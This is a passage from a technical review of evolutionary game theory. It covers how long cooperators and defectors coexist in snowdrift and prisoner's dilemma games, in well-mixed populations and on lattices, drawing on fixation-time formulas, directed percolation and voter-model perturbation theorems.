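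The exact calculations are for the snowdrift game only. A lattice of 9 players has 512 patterns and one of 16 has 65,536, few enough to compute ρ. Cheng and colleagues did this at K = 0.01, 0.1 and 10 and compared 1/(1 − ρ) with the average time in 1,000 simulated runs from random starts. The two agreed closely across the range of c, even though the formula is exact only for a population that starts from μ. Both showed the steep change when the noise was small.

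The match does not explain why the time rises where it does. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that the rise occurs because ρ approaches 1, but this is close to restating that the time becomes long. The payoffs suggest a more specific cause. On the lattice, a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns 4 − 4c + nc/2, and a defector with m cooperating neighbours earns m. These scores are equal when

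$$c = \frac{4-m}{4-n/2},$$

which gives values such as 1/4, 2/7, 1/3, 2/5 and 1/2. When c crosses one of them, the richer of two neighbours becomes the poorer one. If this closes the last route to a uniform state along which players copy only richer neighbours, the population has to wait for somebody to copy a poorer one. At small K that wait is extremely long, as in the three-player example.

The matrix is too big for larger lattices, since even 36 players have about 69 billion possible patterns. Cheng and colleagues therefore simulated a modified snowdrift game in which a population that reaches all C or all D immediately returns to its previous pattern, so the game never ends. With 36 players, c = 0.58 and K = 0.1, the average share of cooperators in the modified game quickly settled at a constant level. In the ordinary game, the share reached the same level just as quickly and stayed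 there for a long time before moving away. The modified game therefore predicts the height of the temporary plateau in the ordinary game.

This prediction is an approximation. *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2011) points out that the long-run distribution of a restarted process depends on where it restarts. The quasi-stationary distribution corresponds to restarting from a random pattern drawn from μ, whereas Cheng and colleagues restart next to a uniform state. The difference hardly matters if takeovers are rare, as they are in a metastable mixture.

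For the prisoner's dilemma, this paper's evidence consists of simulated times and plateaus. The absorption proof and the eigenvalue formula also apply to that game, but neither shows which temptation values let the mixture last.

### How time grows with size in a well-mixed population

In a well-mixed population, the number of cooperators describes the whole state, and theorists can calculate the time directly. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, did so for the Moran process, in which one individual at a time reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness and the offspring replaces a random individual. They calculated how long a single mutant needs to take over, in the cases where it succeeds. Their results for large N are as follows, leaving out constant factors and converting to generations:

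| Game | Generations until takeover |
|---|---|
| One strategy always earns more (strict prisoner's dilemma) | ln N |
| Each strategy earns more when it is common | ln N |
| One-parameter prisoner's dilemma (S = P) | √N |
| No payoff differences | N |
| Each strategy earns more when it is rare (snowdrift) | exponential in N |

Takeover is fast whenever at least one pure strategy is stable. It is slower in the one-parameter game than in a strict prisoner's dilemma, as it is under the replicator equation. Even so, the square root of N is only 100 when N = 10,000. The result for the one-parameter game requires adding a baseline to everyone's fitness so that nobody's is zero.

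In the snowdrift game, payoffs push the population back towards a mixture of cooperators and defectors, so it can reach a uniform state only through a long series of chance changes in the opposite direction. A larger population needs more of these changes, and their probabilities multiply, so the probability of the whole series shrinks exponentially with population size N.

Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, calculated these times for several update rules. Under the Fermi rule, with payoffs averaged over all opponents and multiplied by a selection strength w, the times to reach all C and all D grow as

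$$\tau_C \sim \sqrt{N}\,\exp\!\left[\frac{wN(T-R)^2}{2(T-R+S-P)}\right], \qquad \tau_D \sim \sqrt{N}\,\exp\!\left[\frac{wN(S-P)^2}{2(T-R+S-P)}\right].$$

The shorter of the two times determines how long the mixture lasts. The formulas apply when N is large and w is well above 1/N. In the snowdrift game with b = 2 and c = 1, the exponents are wN/12 for all C and wN/3 for all D. The population reaches all C sooner because the mixture is two-thirds cooperators, which is closer to all C than to all D.

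With w = 1, Assaf and Mobilia's full expression gives a lifetime of tens of thousands of generations for 100 players, tens of millions for 200 and around 10^15 for 400. A snowdrift population of 200 would therefore almost certainly still be mixed after 10,000 generations, the usual length of Roca and colleagues' simulations.

### The same games on a ring

Cooperators and defectors can coexist for a long time in a well-mixed population, yet one strategy can take over quickly when the same game is played on a network. For b = 2 and c = 1, Cooper and colleagues' theorems imply that a large ring reaches full cooperation within a time proportional to its size.

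Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak (2018), in *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection*, found something similar when a single mutant starts on a ring and payoffs strongly affect who reproduces. The mutant's descendants form one unbroken block, so the population can change only at the block's two ends. Payoffs at the ends don't depend on the block's length, unless the block or the gap between its ends is very short. The ring therefore lacks the selection pressure that keeps a well-mixed snowdrift population at its mixture of strategies.

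For some snowdrift payoffs, a successful takeover in a population of N players takes about N³/4 turns under death-birth updating. It takes only 2N − 3 turns under birth-death updating, where an individual first reproduces according to fitness and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. In simulations with ten players and very strong selection, successful takeovers took an average of 218 turns under death-birth updating and 17 under birth-death updating. For a prisoner's dilemma with a benefit of 8 and a cost of 5, successful defectors took over in 48 and 17 turns, respectively.

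With other snowdrift payoffs, birth-death updating on a ring can keep the population cycling between one mutant and two. In the limit of infinitely strong selection, a lone mutant always spreads to a second site and a pair always shrinks back to one, so neither strategy ever takes over. At finite strength, the expected time until one does grows exponentially with the strength of selection. Knowing that a game is a snowdrift game is therefore not enough to predict how long both strategies will last on a ring. On networks with hubs, this time can also grow more slowly than exponentially with population size.

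### The chance of winning is a separate question

Much of the literature covers which strategy is likely to win but not how long that takes. The standard measure is the fixation probability, the chance that a strategy starting with a given number of players takes over the population. If payoffs have no effect in a well-mixed population, each of the N players is equally likely to be the one whose strategy spreads to everyone, so a strategy that starts with i players wins with probability i/N.

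*Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (Altrock and Traulsen, 2008) gives two average times for this neutral case under the Fermi rule. A single mutant among 100 players has a 1% chance of taking over. The population becomes uniform again after about ten generations on average, because the mutant usually disappears almost immediately. When the mutant does take over, the process takes 198 generations on average.

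In the donation game, weak selection changes a mutant's chance of taking over, but to a first approximation it does not change how long a successful takeover lasts. Antal and Scheuring proved that in any given game, a single cooperator among defectors and a single defector among cooperators need the same average time to take over if they succeed, even though one may be much more likely to succeed.

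A higher payoff does not guarantee success either. In Antal and Scheuring's model with R = 1 and T = 1.5, a lone defector in a large population of cooperators takes over with a probability of about one third. Otherwise, defectors die out by chance while they are still rare.

In many papers, selection is said to favour cooperation if a single cooperator's fixation probability exceeds the neutral 1/N. Wang and colleagues use this criterion for networks with ties of different strengths. Bhaumik and Masuda (2026), in *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks*, also judge cooperation by a single cooperator's fixation probability, and their process runs until only one strategy remains. With 100 players, a fixation probability of 1.1% would count as favouring cooperation, even though cooperation would die out 98.9% of the time. The criterion is useful for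 comparing networks, but it does not measure how long a mixture lasts.

In the snowdrift game with b = 2, c = 1 and w = 1, a mixed population of 100 will almost certainly end in all C, but the mixture lasts for tens of thousands of generations first. By Assaf and Mobilia's formula, all C is more than ten billion times as likely an outcome as all D.

### An analogy with infections

Mathematicians have proved sharper results about extinction times for a simpler model, the contact process. Each site of a network is infected or healthy. An infected site recovers at rate 1 and infects each healthy neighbour at rate λ. The all-healthy state is absorbing because a site can only catch the infection from an infected neighbour.

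On a finite network the infection must die out, for the same reason that one strategy must win. With V sites and E links, the chance that every site recovers and none infects another in one unit of time is at least exp(−V − 2λE). *Exponential rate for the contact process extinction time* (2018) uses this to show that the expected extinction time is at most exp(V + 2λE).

The actual time depends on whether λ is above a critical value. *Exponential extinction time of the contact process on finite graphs* (Mountford, Mourrat and colleagues, 2012) summarises the results for a box with sides of length n in d dimensions, when every site starts infected. Below the critical value, the infection dies out in a time proportional to log n. Above it, the time grows exponentially with n^d, the number of sites, and the time divided by its average approaches an exponential distribution. This again means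 that the infection's chance of dying out soon does not depend on how long it has already lasted.

Mountford and colleagues proved that the extinction time also grows exponentially on all connected networks with a limit on the number of neighbours, provided that λ is above the critical value for an infinite line. In *Extinction time for the contact process on general graphs*, Schapira and Valesin (2015) removed the limit on neighbours and proved a slightly weaker result, that the time grows faster than exp(V/(log V)^κ) for any κ above 1.

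The 2012 proof cuts a network into two large parts. An infected part can reinfect the other, so the infection dies out only if both recover at nearly the same time. The expected time to extinction for the whole network is therefore roughly the product of the times for the two parts, and repeating the cut shows that this time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Extinction times would plausibly grow the same way in a lattice game where clusters of cooperators can spread and replace clusters that die out.

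The contact process is only an analogy, so its theorems do not establish exponential lifetimes in the spatial prisoner's dilemma. It has one absorbing state instead of two, and its sites recover at the same rate whatever their neighbours do. More importantly, infecting an extra site can never shorten the infection, whereas an extra cooperator raises the earnings of neighbouring defectors and may cause more cooperators to switch to defection.

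### Which limit comes first

Whether cooperators and defectors coexist "in the long run" can depend on whether time or population size goes to infinity first. Let x be the share of cooperators and consider x(1 − x), which is zero when the population is uniform. In a finite population that meets the conditions of the absorption proof, its average approaches zero as time passes. Repeating this for larger and larger populations gives zero every time:

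$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\,\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathrm{E}[x(1-x)] = 0.$$

Now reverse the order. In a well-mixed snowdrift game with b = 2 and c = 1, letting N go to infinity at a fixed time removes the random fluctuations and leaves a smooth equation with the same resting point as the replicator equation. As time then goes to infinity, x approaches 2/3, and

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{N\to\infty} \mathrm{E}[x(1-x)] = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{9}.$$

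Both results are correct, and Faure and Schreiber's theorem connects them for a broad class of models, including some evolutionary games. If the system without random fluctuations has an attractor in which all the strategies survive, then under the theorem's conditions the quasi-stationary distribution concentrates on such attractors as the population grows. The expected time to takeover grows exponentially with population size. *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* (2020) reports the same concentration in a two-population game called the Battle of the Sexes, where the distribution shrinks to a single point in the limit of infinite population size.

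Taking population size to infinity before time does not always produce coexistence. In a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperators, x, approaches zero whichever limit is taken first. Even when the order of the limits changes the result, that does not prove that payoffs sustain the mixture. If payoffs have no effect, an infinite well-mixed population that starts with 50% cooperators keeps that share forever because random drift becomes infinitely slow.

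Whether a simulation ends with one strategy or a mixture depends on how long it runs relative to the expected time to takeover. In the 100-player snowdrift example, both strategies would usually still be present after 1,000 generations, but almost never after a million. With 200 players, both would nearly always remain even after a million generations.

On a lattice, taking the large-population limit first means studying an infinite lattice. Step 3 of the absorption proof then fails, because no finite series of conversions can eliminate infinitely many defectors.

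## Do large simulations with random imitation find a lasting mixture?

Large simulations find a lasting mixture, but only for a limited range of the temptation b. Szabó and Tőke simulated up to a million players who copied one another under the Fermi rule. Cooperators took over when b was below one threshold, and defectors took over when it was above a second, higher one. Between the two thresholds, both strategies survived at a steady average share. Later simulations found similar mixtures, although the range of b that produces them depends heavily on the noise, the lattice and whether players also play against themselves.

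### Three ranges of temptation

Szabó and Tőke used square lattices with 200 to 1,000 players on each side. Each player played against its four neighbours and itself. Each run started from a random arrangement, and players updated their strategies one at a time.

At a noise level of K = 0.1, the share of cooperators was 51.5% at b = 1.4 and fell to zero at b = 1.8472. It fell in steps near b = 4/3, above which 3b exceeds 4, and near b = 3/2, above which 2b exceeds 3. These steps became sharper as the noise decreased. At K = 0.5, cooperators took over below b = 1.2687, defectors took over above b = 1.6644, and the two coexisted in between.

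Szabó and Tőke found that both thresholds were lower with eight neighbours instead of four, and the second was below 1.4 at all three noise levels they list (0.02, 0.1 and 0.5). This fits Huberman and Glance's finding that cooperation collapses between b = 1.8 and b = 2 when players don't all update at the same time.

Self-play makes a big difference. For four neighbours without self-play at K = 0.4, Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators take over when the temptation is below 0.9520, defectors take over when it is above 1.07277, and the two coexist in between. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the temptation exceeds 1, the reward for mutual cooperation. So in this version, a prisoner's dilemma ends either in a mixture or in all D, and the mixture requires a temptation less than 8% above that reward.

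### How each strategy dies out

Just below the second threshold, the few remaining cooperators live in scattered colonies among defectors. Players at the edge of a colony keep switching strategies, so its position, size and shape change. A colony can split, merge with another or disappear. New colonies can only come from existing ones.

Just above the first threshold, the roles are reversed, and small "gangs" of defectors wander among cooperators. With self-play and b = 1.222, a lone defector earns 4b = 4.89 and each of its neighbours earns 4, so one of them soon copies it. The two defectors now earn 3b = 3.67 each, less than the 4 earned by the cooperators next to them, so one of the two soon becomes a cooperator. If the original defector switches, the gang has moved by one site.

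Such a pair tends to shrink only if 3b < 4, or b < 4/3. Without self-play, the adjacent cooperators earn 3 instead of 4, and the condition becomes b < 1. This helps explain why all C is no longer an outcome in the prisoner's dilemma when players don't play against themselves.

Gangs merge when they meet. They can also split, for example if a third defector joins a pair to form a row and the middle one then switches back to cooperating. A lone defector disappears if it copies a cooperator with a lower payoff. At b = 1.222, this happens on about one in 7,000 of its turns at K = 0.1, but on about 14% of its turns at K = 0.5.

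### Why the starting share drops out

A simple equation captures the balance between these events. Let n be the density of gangs (or colonies), s the rate at which each one splits, d the rate at which each one dies, and m a constant for how readily they merge. Merging requires two groups to meet, so it becomes more frequent in proportion to n². If the groups are spread evenly,

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = (s-d)n - mn^2.$$

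When s is greater than d, the density settles at

$$n^* = \frac{s-d}{m},$$

which does not depend on the initial density. If there are too many groups, they merge faster than they split, and if there are too few, they multiply. When s is smaller than d, they die out. The threshold is where the two rates are equal.

Under Nowak and May's fixed rule, isolated defectors don't move, merge or split when the temptation b is below 4/3, so the number left at the end depends on the starting pattern. Szabó and Tőke point out that random movement removes this dependence and makes full cooperation possible at temptations above 1. Szabó and Fáth similarly write that frozen patterns don't occur under the Fermi rule with one-at-a-time updating.

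Hauert compared populations that began with about 20% and 80% cooperators under other random rules, and the initial difference also largely disappeared, except in games with T < 1 and S < 0, which are not prisoner's dilemmas. His runs were short, and he warns that populations near a transition can take an extremely long time to settle.

A population that starts with very few cooperators can still lose them all by chance. The simulations therefore suggest that the long-run mixture doesn't depend on the starting proportions, but only if the population starts with enough cooperators and defectors.

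### Directed percolation

The wandering colonies resemble a process called directed percolation. Hinrichsen (2000), in *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States*, explains it with water seeping through porous rock. Each channel between neighbouring pores is open with probability p, and water can only flow downwards. If p is below a critical value, the water always stops at some depth. Above that value, the water has a positive chance of flowing forever in an infinitely deep rock.

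If depth represents time, each horizontal layer is a snapshot of the process. A wet pore can wet one pore in the next layer (it moves), two pores (it branches) or none (it dies). Two wet pores can also wet the same pore below (they merge). Once a whole layer is dry, every later layer is dry too. Cooperator colonies also move, branch, die and merge, and a population without cooperators corresponds to a dry layer. The contact process, the infection model from the previous section, behaves the same way.

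Different models have different critical values, but many of them share the same behaviour close to the critical value. Physicists say that such models belong to the same universality class. For directed percolation in two spatial dimensions, the density of active sites disappears as a power of the distance from the threshold, with an exponent β of about 0.58. In the lattice game this would mean

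$$c \propto (b_{c2}-b)^{\beta},$$

where c is the share of cooperators and b_c2 is the second threshold. Halving the distance to the threshold then reduces the share by about a third. The equation for evenly spread groups gives an exponent of 1 instead, so it would predict a reduction by half. That equation ignores the uneven spacing of real colonies, which matters most when they are rare.

Szabó and Tőke's estimates are close to the directed percolation value:

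| Noise | Transition | Threshold b | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.1 | Cooperators disappear | 1.8472 | 0.56 ± 0.03 |
| K = 0.5 | Defectors disappear | 1.2687 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
| K = 0.5 | Cooperators disappear | 1.6644 | 0.59 ± 0.03 |

The first threshold at K = 0.1 is missing because the data there did not follow a power law. Szabó and Tőke attribute this to the gangs' rates of movement, splitting and death, which change very unevenly with b when noise is low. Their explanation is plausible, since the data did follow a power law at K = 0.5, but the low-noise case remains unconfirmed.

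Theory also gives a reason to expect the match. Hans-Karl Janssen and Peter Grassberger conjectured in the early 1980s that a model belongs to this class if its activity fades out continuously into a single absorbing state, a single positive quantity measures that activity, its interactions are short-range, and it has no special symmetries or built-in irregularities. *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) describes the conjecture as unproven but strongly supported by numerical evidence.

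The lattice game has two absorbing states, all C and all D, so it appears to violate the conjecture's first condition. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, explain why all C need not matter. When T is above 1, a few defectors in an almost fully cooperative population tend to multiply, at least in their well-mixed approximation. The population therefore moves away from all C, and only all D acts as an end point when cooperators are dying out. The payoffs also differ for C and D, which rules out the symmetry that would put the model in another class.

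Villegas and Meloni ran much larger simulations than those of 1998. They used triangular lattices, where each player has six neighbours, with up to 4,096 players along each side. They set R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.1 and K = 1 and varied S instead of b. In hundreds of millions of runs, they placed one cooperator among defectors and measured how its descendants spread. At the threshold, the chance that any cooperators were left after time t fell as t^−0.44, compared with t^−0.45 for directed percolation. The average number of cooperators grew as t^0.22, compared with t^0.23 for directed percolation.

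Their threshold was S = 0.03754, slightly inside the snowdrift game. So with these values of T and K, cooperators die out throughout the prisoner's dilemma, where S is negative. The result is strong evidence about how cooperators disappear, but it doesn't show a mixture in the prisoner's dilemma. Villegas and Meloni found the same exponents, within error, when players interacted only in groups of three.

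Other rules can produce the same kind of transition. In *Dynamic Phase Transition in Prisoner's Dilemma on a Lattice with Stochastic Modifications*, Saif and Gade (2009) let players copy their most successful neighbour but also made a fraction of cooperators switch to D at random in every step. As this fraction increased, the population changed from a mixture to all D, with directed percolation exponents. The conjecture doesn't cover abrupt transitions, such as the one Roca and colleagues note under the fixed "copy the best neighbour" rule, where cooperators disappear as the temptation rises.

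### More noise can help cooperators

Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, mapped the second threshold over a wide range of noise, using lattices with 400 to 2,000 players on each side and no self-play. On the square lattice, the threshold was highest at a noise level of about K = 0.32. It approached 1 as noise became very small or very large, so in either limit defectors take over in a prisoner's dilemma.

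As a result, raising the noise at a fixed temptation can first create a mixture and then destroy it. For a temptation of b = 1.03, Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators and defectors coexist when the noise K is between 0.0841 and 1.151, and that only defectors survive outside that range.

When noise is high, players copy almost at random, so the advantage cooperators get from clustering hardly affects who copies whom. It is less obvious why low noise also harms cooperators, but a small example suggests a cause.

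In a two-by-two block of cooperators on a square lattice otherwise full of defectors, each cooperator earns 2, and a defector next to the block earns b. If one of these defectors switches to C, the defector beside it along the same side of the block then has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b. That defector can copy only cooperators earning 2 or 1, because the block cooperator that now earns 3 is diagonal to it. When b is just above 1, the neighbour earning 2 does only slightly worse than the defector. Moderate noise therefore makes the defector fairly likely to copy that neighbour, while very low noise all but prevents it.

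### Triangles change the result

Each player on the kagome lattice also has four neighbours, but the lattice is made of triangles that meet at their corners, so each player belongs to two. Szabó and colleagues found that the threshold on this lattice was b = 3/2 without noise and fell steadily as noise increased.

Szabó and Fáth explain how cooperators spread on such a lattice. Start with one triangle of cooperators among defectors. Each cooperator earns 2, and a defector next to one of them earns b. Suppose a defector in an adjoining triangle switches to C. The cooperator at the corner shared by the two triangles now earns 3. The last defector in the adjoining triangle has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b, but it is also a neighbour of the cooperator earning 3. It can therefore copy a richer player if

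$$2b < 3, \quad \text{so} \quad b < \tfrac{3}{2}.$$

The new triangle is then complete, and the process can repeat. The new cooperator may switch back before the triangle is complete, but cooperators no longer need noise to spread. Separate branches of cooperators eventually block one another at the defectors between them, which keeps defectors in the population.

Szabó and colleagues conjectured that cooperators survive at very low noise only if overlapping triangles form a connected structure across the whole network. Their results for several regular lattices fit this, although some were preliminary:

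| Lattice | Neighbours | Do overlapping triangles span it? | Cooperators as noise approaches zero (b just above 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | No | Die out |
| Square | 4 | No | Die out |
| Linked groups of four | 4 | No | Die out |
| Cubic | 6 | No | Die out |
| Kagome | 4 | Yes | Survive |
| Triangular | 6 | Yes | Survive |
| Square with diagonals | 8 | Yes | Survive |
| Body-centred cubic | 8 | Yes | Survive |

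In the linked groups of four, all members of a group are neighbours of one another, so there are plenty of triangles, but only single links connect one group to the next. Cooperators do about as well there as on a square lattice. Their success depends on whether the triangles connect across the population, not on how many there are.

One-dimensional lattices are an exception. When each player on a ring has two neighbours on either side, the connections form overlapping triangles all the way round, yet the second threshold approaches 1 at very low noise. Szabó and Fáth report that above a certain noise level there is no mixture, and the outcome changes directly from all C to all D as b increases. They call these results preliminary because the populations changed extremely slowly.

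Random networks in which every player has four neighbours behave much like the square lattice. *Cooperation in noisy case* reports somewhat more cooperation on these networks and attributes the difference to the absence of loops. *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph* (2023) finds a similar pattern in random networks of 1,024 players, where cooperators tended to die out at very low noise and the mixture tended to persist at higher noise.

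The contrast between lattices also appears in the public goods game. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2023) reports that cooperators did best at an intermediate noise level of about 0.25 on the square lattice and with no noise on the triangular lattice. The pattern may not extend to less regular arrangements, because more noise helped cooperators survive at higher temptations in *Social dilemmas in off-lattice populations* (2021), where players do not occupy lattice sites.

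### Approximating the lattice with small clusters

Researchers have also tried to calculate the thresholds without simulating every player. The well-mixed equation includes only the overall share of cooperators, so it fails to predict the mixture. The pair approximation also includes how often neighbours have the same or different strategies. Larger versions include every possible pattern of strategies on a small cluster of sites and estimate the surroundings from overlapping clusters. Szabó and Tőke's six-site version required 20 variables.

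These methods work well where the two strategies coexist. At K = 0.1, Szabó and Tőke's calculations with clusters of four, five and six sites agreed satisfactorily with their simulations in that range, although the pair approximation differed noticeably. The same approach reproduced the kagome threshold of 3/2 at zero noise with clusters of only three or five sites.

On the square lattice without self-play, the pair approximation predicts that the second threshold rises to 2 as noise approaches zero, but in simulations it falls to 1. Approximations based on two-by-two and three-by-three clusters of sites reproduce the general shape of the threshold curve, which peaks at intermediate noise. At K = 0.4, the three-by-three version gives a threshold of 1.0661, close to the simulated 1.07277.

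Near a threshold, none of these approximations correctly describes how a strategy disappears. In Szabó and Tőke's model, the four-site and six-site versions predict that the share of cooperators falls linearly to zero, and the five-site version predicts a sudden jump, but the simulations show neither. Close to extinction, the remaining colonies are far apart, and whether they survive depends on distances much larger than the cluster.

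The pair approximation is more accurate when payoffs barely affect copying. *Analytical Framework for the Approximate Master Equation* (2026) found that it closely matched simulations of a prisoner's dilemma under weak selection, while the well-mixed equation did not. In that case, the pair approximation predicts that cooperation declines steadily until only defectors remain, so there is no lasting mixture.

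More detailed equations track how many cooperating neighbours each player has. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) used them for networks where everyone has four neighbours. Without noise, cooperators could survive if the game multiplied contributions by more than 2.5, and this threshold rose towards 5 as noise increased. The accompanying simulations had 100,000 players but lasted only 5,000 generations.

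### From a finite lattice to an infinite one

None of these simulations shows a permanent mixture, because every lattice was finite and under the Fermi rule one strategy would eventually have taken over. The thresholds are estimates for an infinite lattice. Hinrichsen likewise defines the steady active state of directed percolation for an infinite system.

Comparing lattice sizes makes the extrapolation more convincing. Villegas and Meloni started lattices of 256 to 4,096 players a side with 50% cooperators, exactly at the threshold, and tracked the decline in cooperators. All sizes followed the same curve at first. A lattice with L players on each side departed from that curve after roughly L^1.77 generations, or about 18,000 for the smallest lattice and over two million for the largest. Until then, a finite lattice approximates an infinite one well.

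The match with directed percolation also strengthens the analogy with the contact process, whose lifetime above the critical value grows exponentially with lattice size. But the measured exponents describe the game only near its thresholds, so they do not prove that its lifetime grows the same way. Szabó and Tőke give no run lengths or times to takeover, so their results cannot show how long a mixture would last on a lattice of a given size.

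## What has been proved about an infinite lattice?

Mathematicians have proved that cooperators and defectors can coexist forever on an infinite lattice in some games, and that one strategy takes over in many others. The most complete results are for lattices of three or more dimensions where payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. Under those conditions, one strategy takes over in the donation game, except possibly at an exact tie, while both can persist in the one-parameter game. None of these theorems covers the setting used in most simulations, the Fermi rule at low noise on a square lattice.

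### Takeover and coexistence in an infinite population

An infinite lattice that starts with infinitely many players of each kind cannot become uniform in a finite time, so "takeover" needs a different definition. In *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, Durrett (2014) says that a strategy takes over if, for any finite box, the probability that everyone inside uses it from time t onwards approaches 1 as t grows.

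Coexistence means that the process has a stationary distribution with infinitely many cooperators and infinitely many defectors. A distribution is stationary if drawing the starting pattern from it gives the pattern at every later time the same distribution. The definition requires infinitely many players of each kind to exclude cases such as a coin toss between all cooperators and all defectors, which is also stationary even though no single run contains both.

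Coexistence in this sense is permanent, unlike the quasi-stationary mixtures of finite populations. But the definition requires only that a lasting mixture exist, so some starting configurations may not lead to it.

### The voter model

The proofs start from the voter model, in which each player occasionally copies a random neighbour, regardless of payoffs. Death-birth updating becomes the voter model when w = 0. The Fermi rule also becomes the voter model at infinite noise, but runs at half the speed.

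The voter model is easy to analyse backwards in time. A player's current strategy came from a neighbour, who had copied it from another neighbour, and so on. This trail of sources is a random walk. The trails of two players move independently until they land on the same site, then merge. Two players have the same strategy if their trails merge before reaching the start; otherwise their strategies come from two different starting players.

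In one or two dimensions, two such walks always meet eventually. Any two players therefore become almost certain to agree, and the lattice divides into ever larger regions of C and D. In three or more dimensions, the walks may never meet, so neighbours can disagree forever.

On a cubic lattice, where each player has six neighbours, the trails of two adjacent players have a probability of about 0.66 of never meeting. (Durrett prints 0.6405, apparently because two digits were swapped in a standard constant, giving 1.561 instead of 1.516. The inverse of 1.516 is 0.6595.) If half the players start as cooperators, the long-run chance that two neighbours differ is therefore 33%, compared with 50% in a random arrangement.

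In the voter model on an infinite lattice, the expected share of cooperators never changes. In three dimensions, a lasting mixture exists for every possible share of cooperators, and even a slight payoff effect can determine which mixture survives.

### From a game to an equation

Durrett gives each player a fitness of 1 + w × payoff, where the payoff is an average over the player's neighbours. When w is small, almost every update is the same as in the voter model, and payoffs change the odds only slightly. Cox, Durrett and Perkins developed the general theory of such small changes in *Voter Model Perturbations and Reaction Diffusion Equations* (2011). Durrett applies it to games in four steps:

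1. Random copying quickly arranges each neighbourhood into the voter model's pattern for the current local share of cooperators, u.
2. Payoffs change u much more slowly, over about 1/w generations. The neighbourhood therefore always has time to adjust, and we can calculate the effect of payoffs by averaging over the voter model's pattern.
3. Now view the lattice from further away, with 1/√w sites as the unit of length and 1/w generations as the unit of time. For w = 0.01, these units are 10 sites and 100 generations.
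4. As w approaches zero, the local share follows a reaction-diffusion equation:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta u + \varphi(u).$$

The first term on the right describes how random copying evens out differences between places, and σ² depends on how far away the copied neighbours are. The reaction term φ(u) describes the effect of payoffs. Durrett shows that, apart from a positive constant, it is the replicator equation of a modified game:

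| | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | R | S + θ |
| Defector earns | T − θ | P |

The lattice has the same effect as adding θ to the cooperator's payoff and subtracting θ from the defector's whenever the two meet. The size and sign of θ depend on the game, the lattice and the update rule.

Durrett's main theorem for two strategies says that, for small enough w, the modified game determines the outcome on the infinite lattice:

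| Do rare cooperators gain (S + θ > P)? | Do rare defectors gain (T − θ > R)? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Coexistence, with a share of cooperators close to ū |
| No | Yes | Defectors take over |
| Yes | No | Cooperators take over |
| No | No | Cooperators take over if ū < 1/2, defectors if ū > 1/2 |

Here ū is the share at which both strategies earn the same in the modified game:

$$\bar u = \frac{S+\theta-P}{(S+\theta-P)+(T-\theta-R)}.$$

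In the snowdrift game with b = 2 and c = 1, for example, θ is about 0.26 under birth-death updating on the cubic lattice. The lasting mixture has about 84% cooperators, compared with two-thirds in a well-mixed population. The theorem requires w to be small but gives no explicit bound.

### The donation game

For the donation game, we can derive the reaction term directly from the trails. Let $p_k$ be the average chance that the trails of two players never meet if the players are k random steps apart. When they are at different sites, letting one trail take another step leaves this chance unchanged on average. When the k steps have led back to the starting site, the two trails are already together, but one more step would separate them. Therefore

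$$p_{k+1} = p_k + p_1 \times \Pr(k\text{ steps lead back to the start}).$$

A single step cannot lead back, so $p_2 = p_1$. Two steps lead back with probability 1/κ, so $p_3 = p_1(1 + 1/\kappa)$. Durrett calls κ the effective number of neighbours, which equals the actual number when a player is equally likely to copy any of them.

Under death-birth updating, a player dies and two of its neighbours compete for the empty site. These rivals are two steps apart. If one is a cooperator and the other a defector, the cooperator has the disadvantage of having paid c. Its possible advantage is that its own neighbours are more likely to be cooperators than the defector's neighbours are. The cooperator is one step from its own neighbours and three steps from its rival's, so this advantage is proportional to $p_3 - p_1$. Altogether,

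$$\varphi(u) = \left[b(p_3-p_1)-c\,p_2\right]u(1-u) = p_1\left(\frac{b}{\kappa}-c\right)u(1-u).$$

The factor in brackets does not depend on u, so the same strategy has the advantage at every value of u. Cooperators take over if b/c is greater than κ, and defectors take over if it is smaller. There is no lasting mixture in either case. When b/c equals κ, the reaction term is zero and the theorem does not determine the outcome.

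Ohtsuki and colleagues had already found this rule with the pair approximation. In a finite population of size N, it usually means only that a single cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N, whereas on the infinite lattice it means that cooperators are certain to take over.

Under birth-death updating, an offspring replaces a player next to its parent, so the rivals are one step apart. The cooperator is then one step from its own neighbours and two from its rival's. Since $p_2 = p_1$, the benefit cancels out and

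$$\varphi(u) = -c\,p_1\,u(1-u).$$

Defectors take over however large the benefit is.

On the cubic lattice with c = 1 and death-birth updating, the critical benefit is 6. The reaction term is 0.11u(1 − u) at b = 7 and −0.11u(1 − u) at b = 5. With w = 0.01, the equation predicts that cooperators take about 4,000 generations to go from 10% to 90% of an evenly mixed lattice at b = 7, and that defectors take equally long at b = 5.

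### The one-parameter game can keep both strategies

In the donation game, a player who switches from C to D gains exactly c, whatever its opponent does. In other games this gain depends on the opponent, so which strategy has the advantage can change with the share of cooperators. Small payoff effects can then produce a mixture of cooperators and defectors, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

For death-birth updating, Durrett's formula is

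$$\theta = \frac{m}{a}(R+S-T-P)+\frac{p_1}{\kappa a}(T-S).$$

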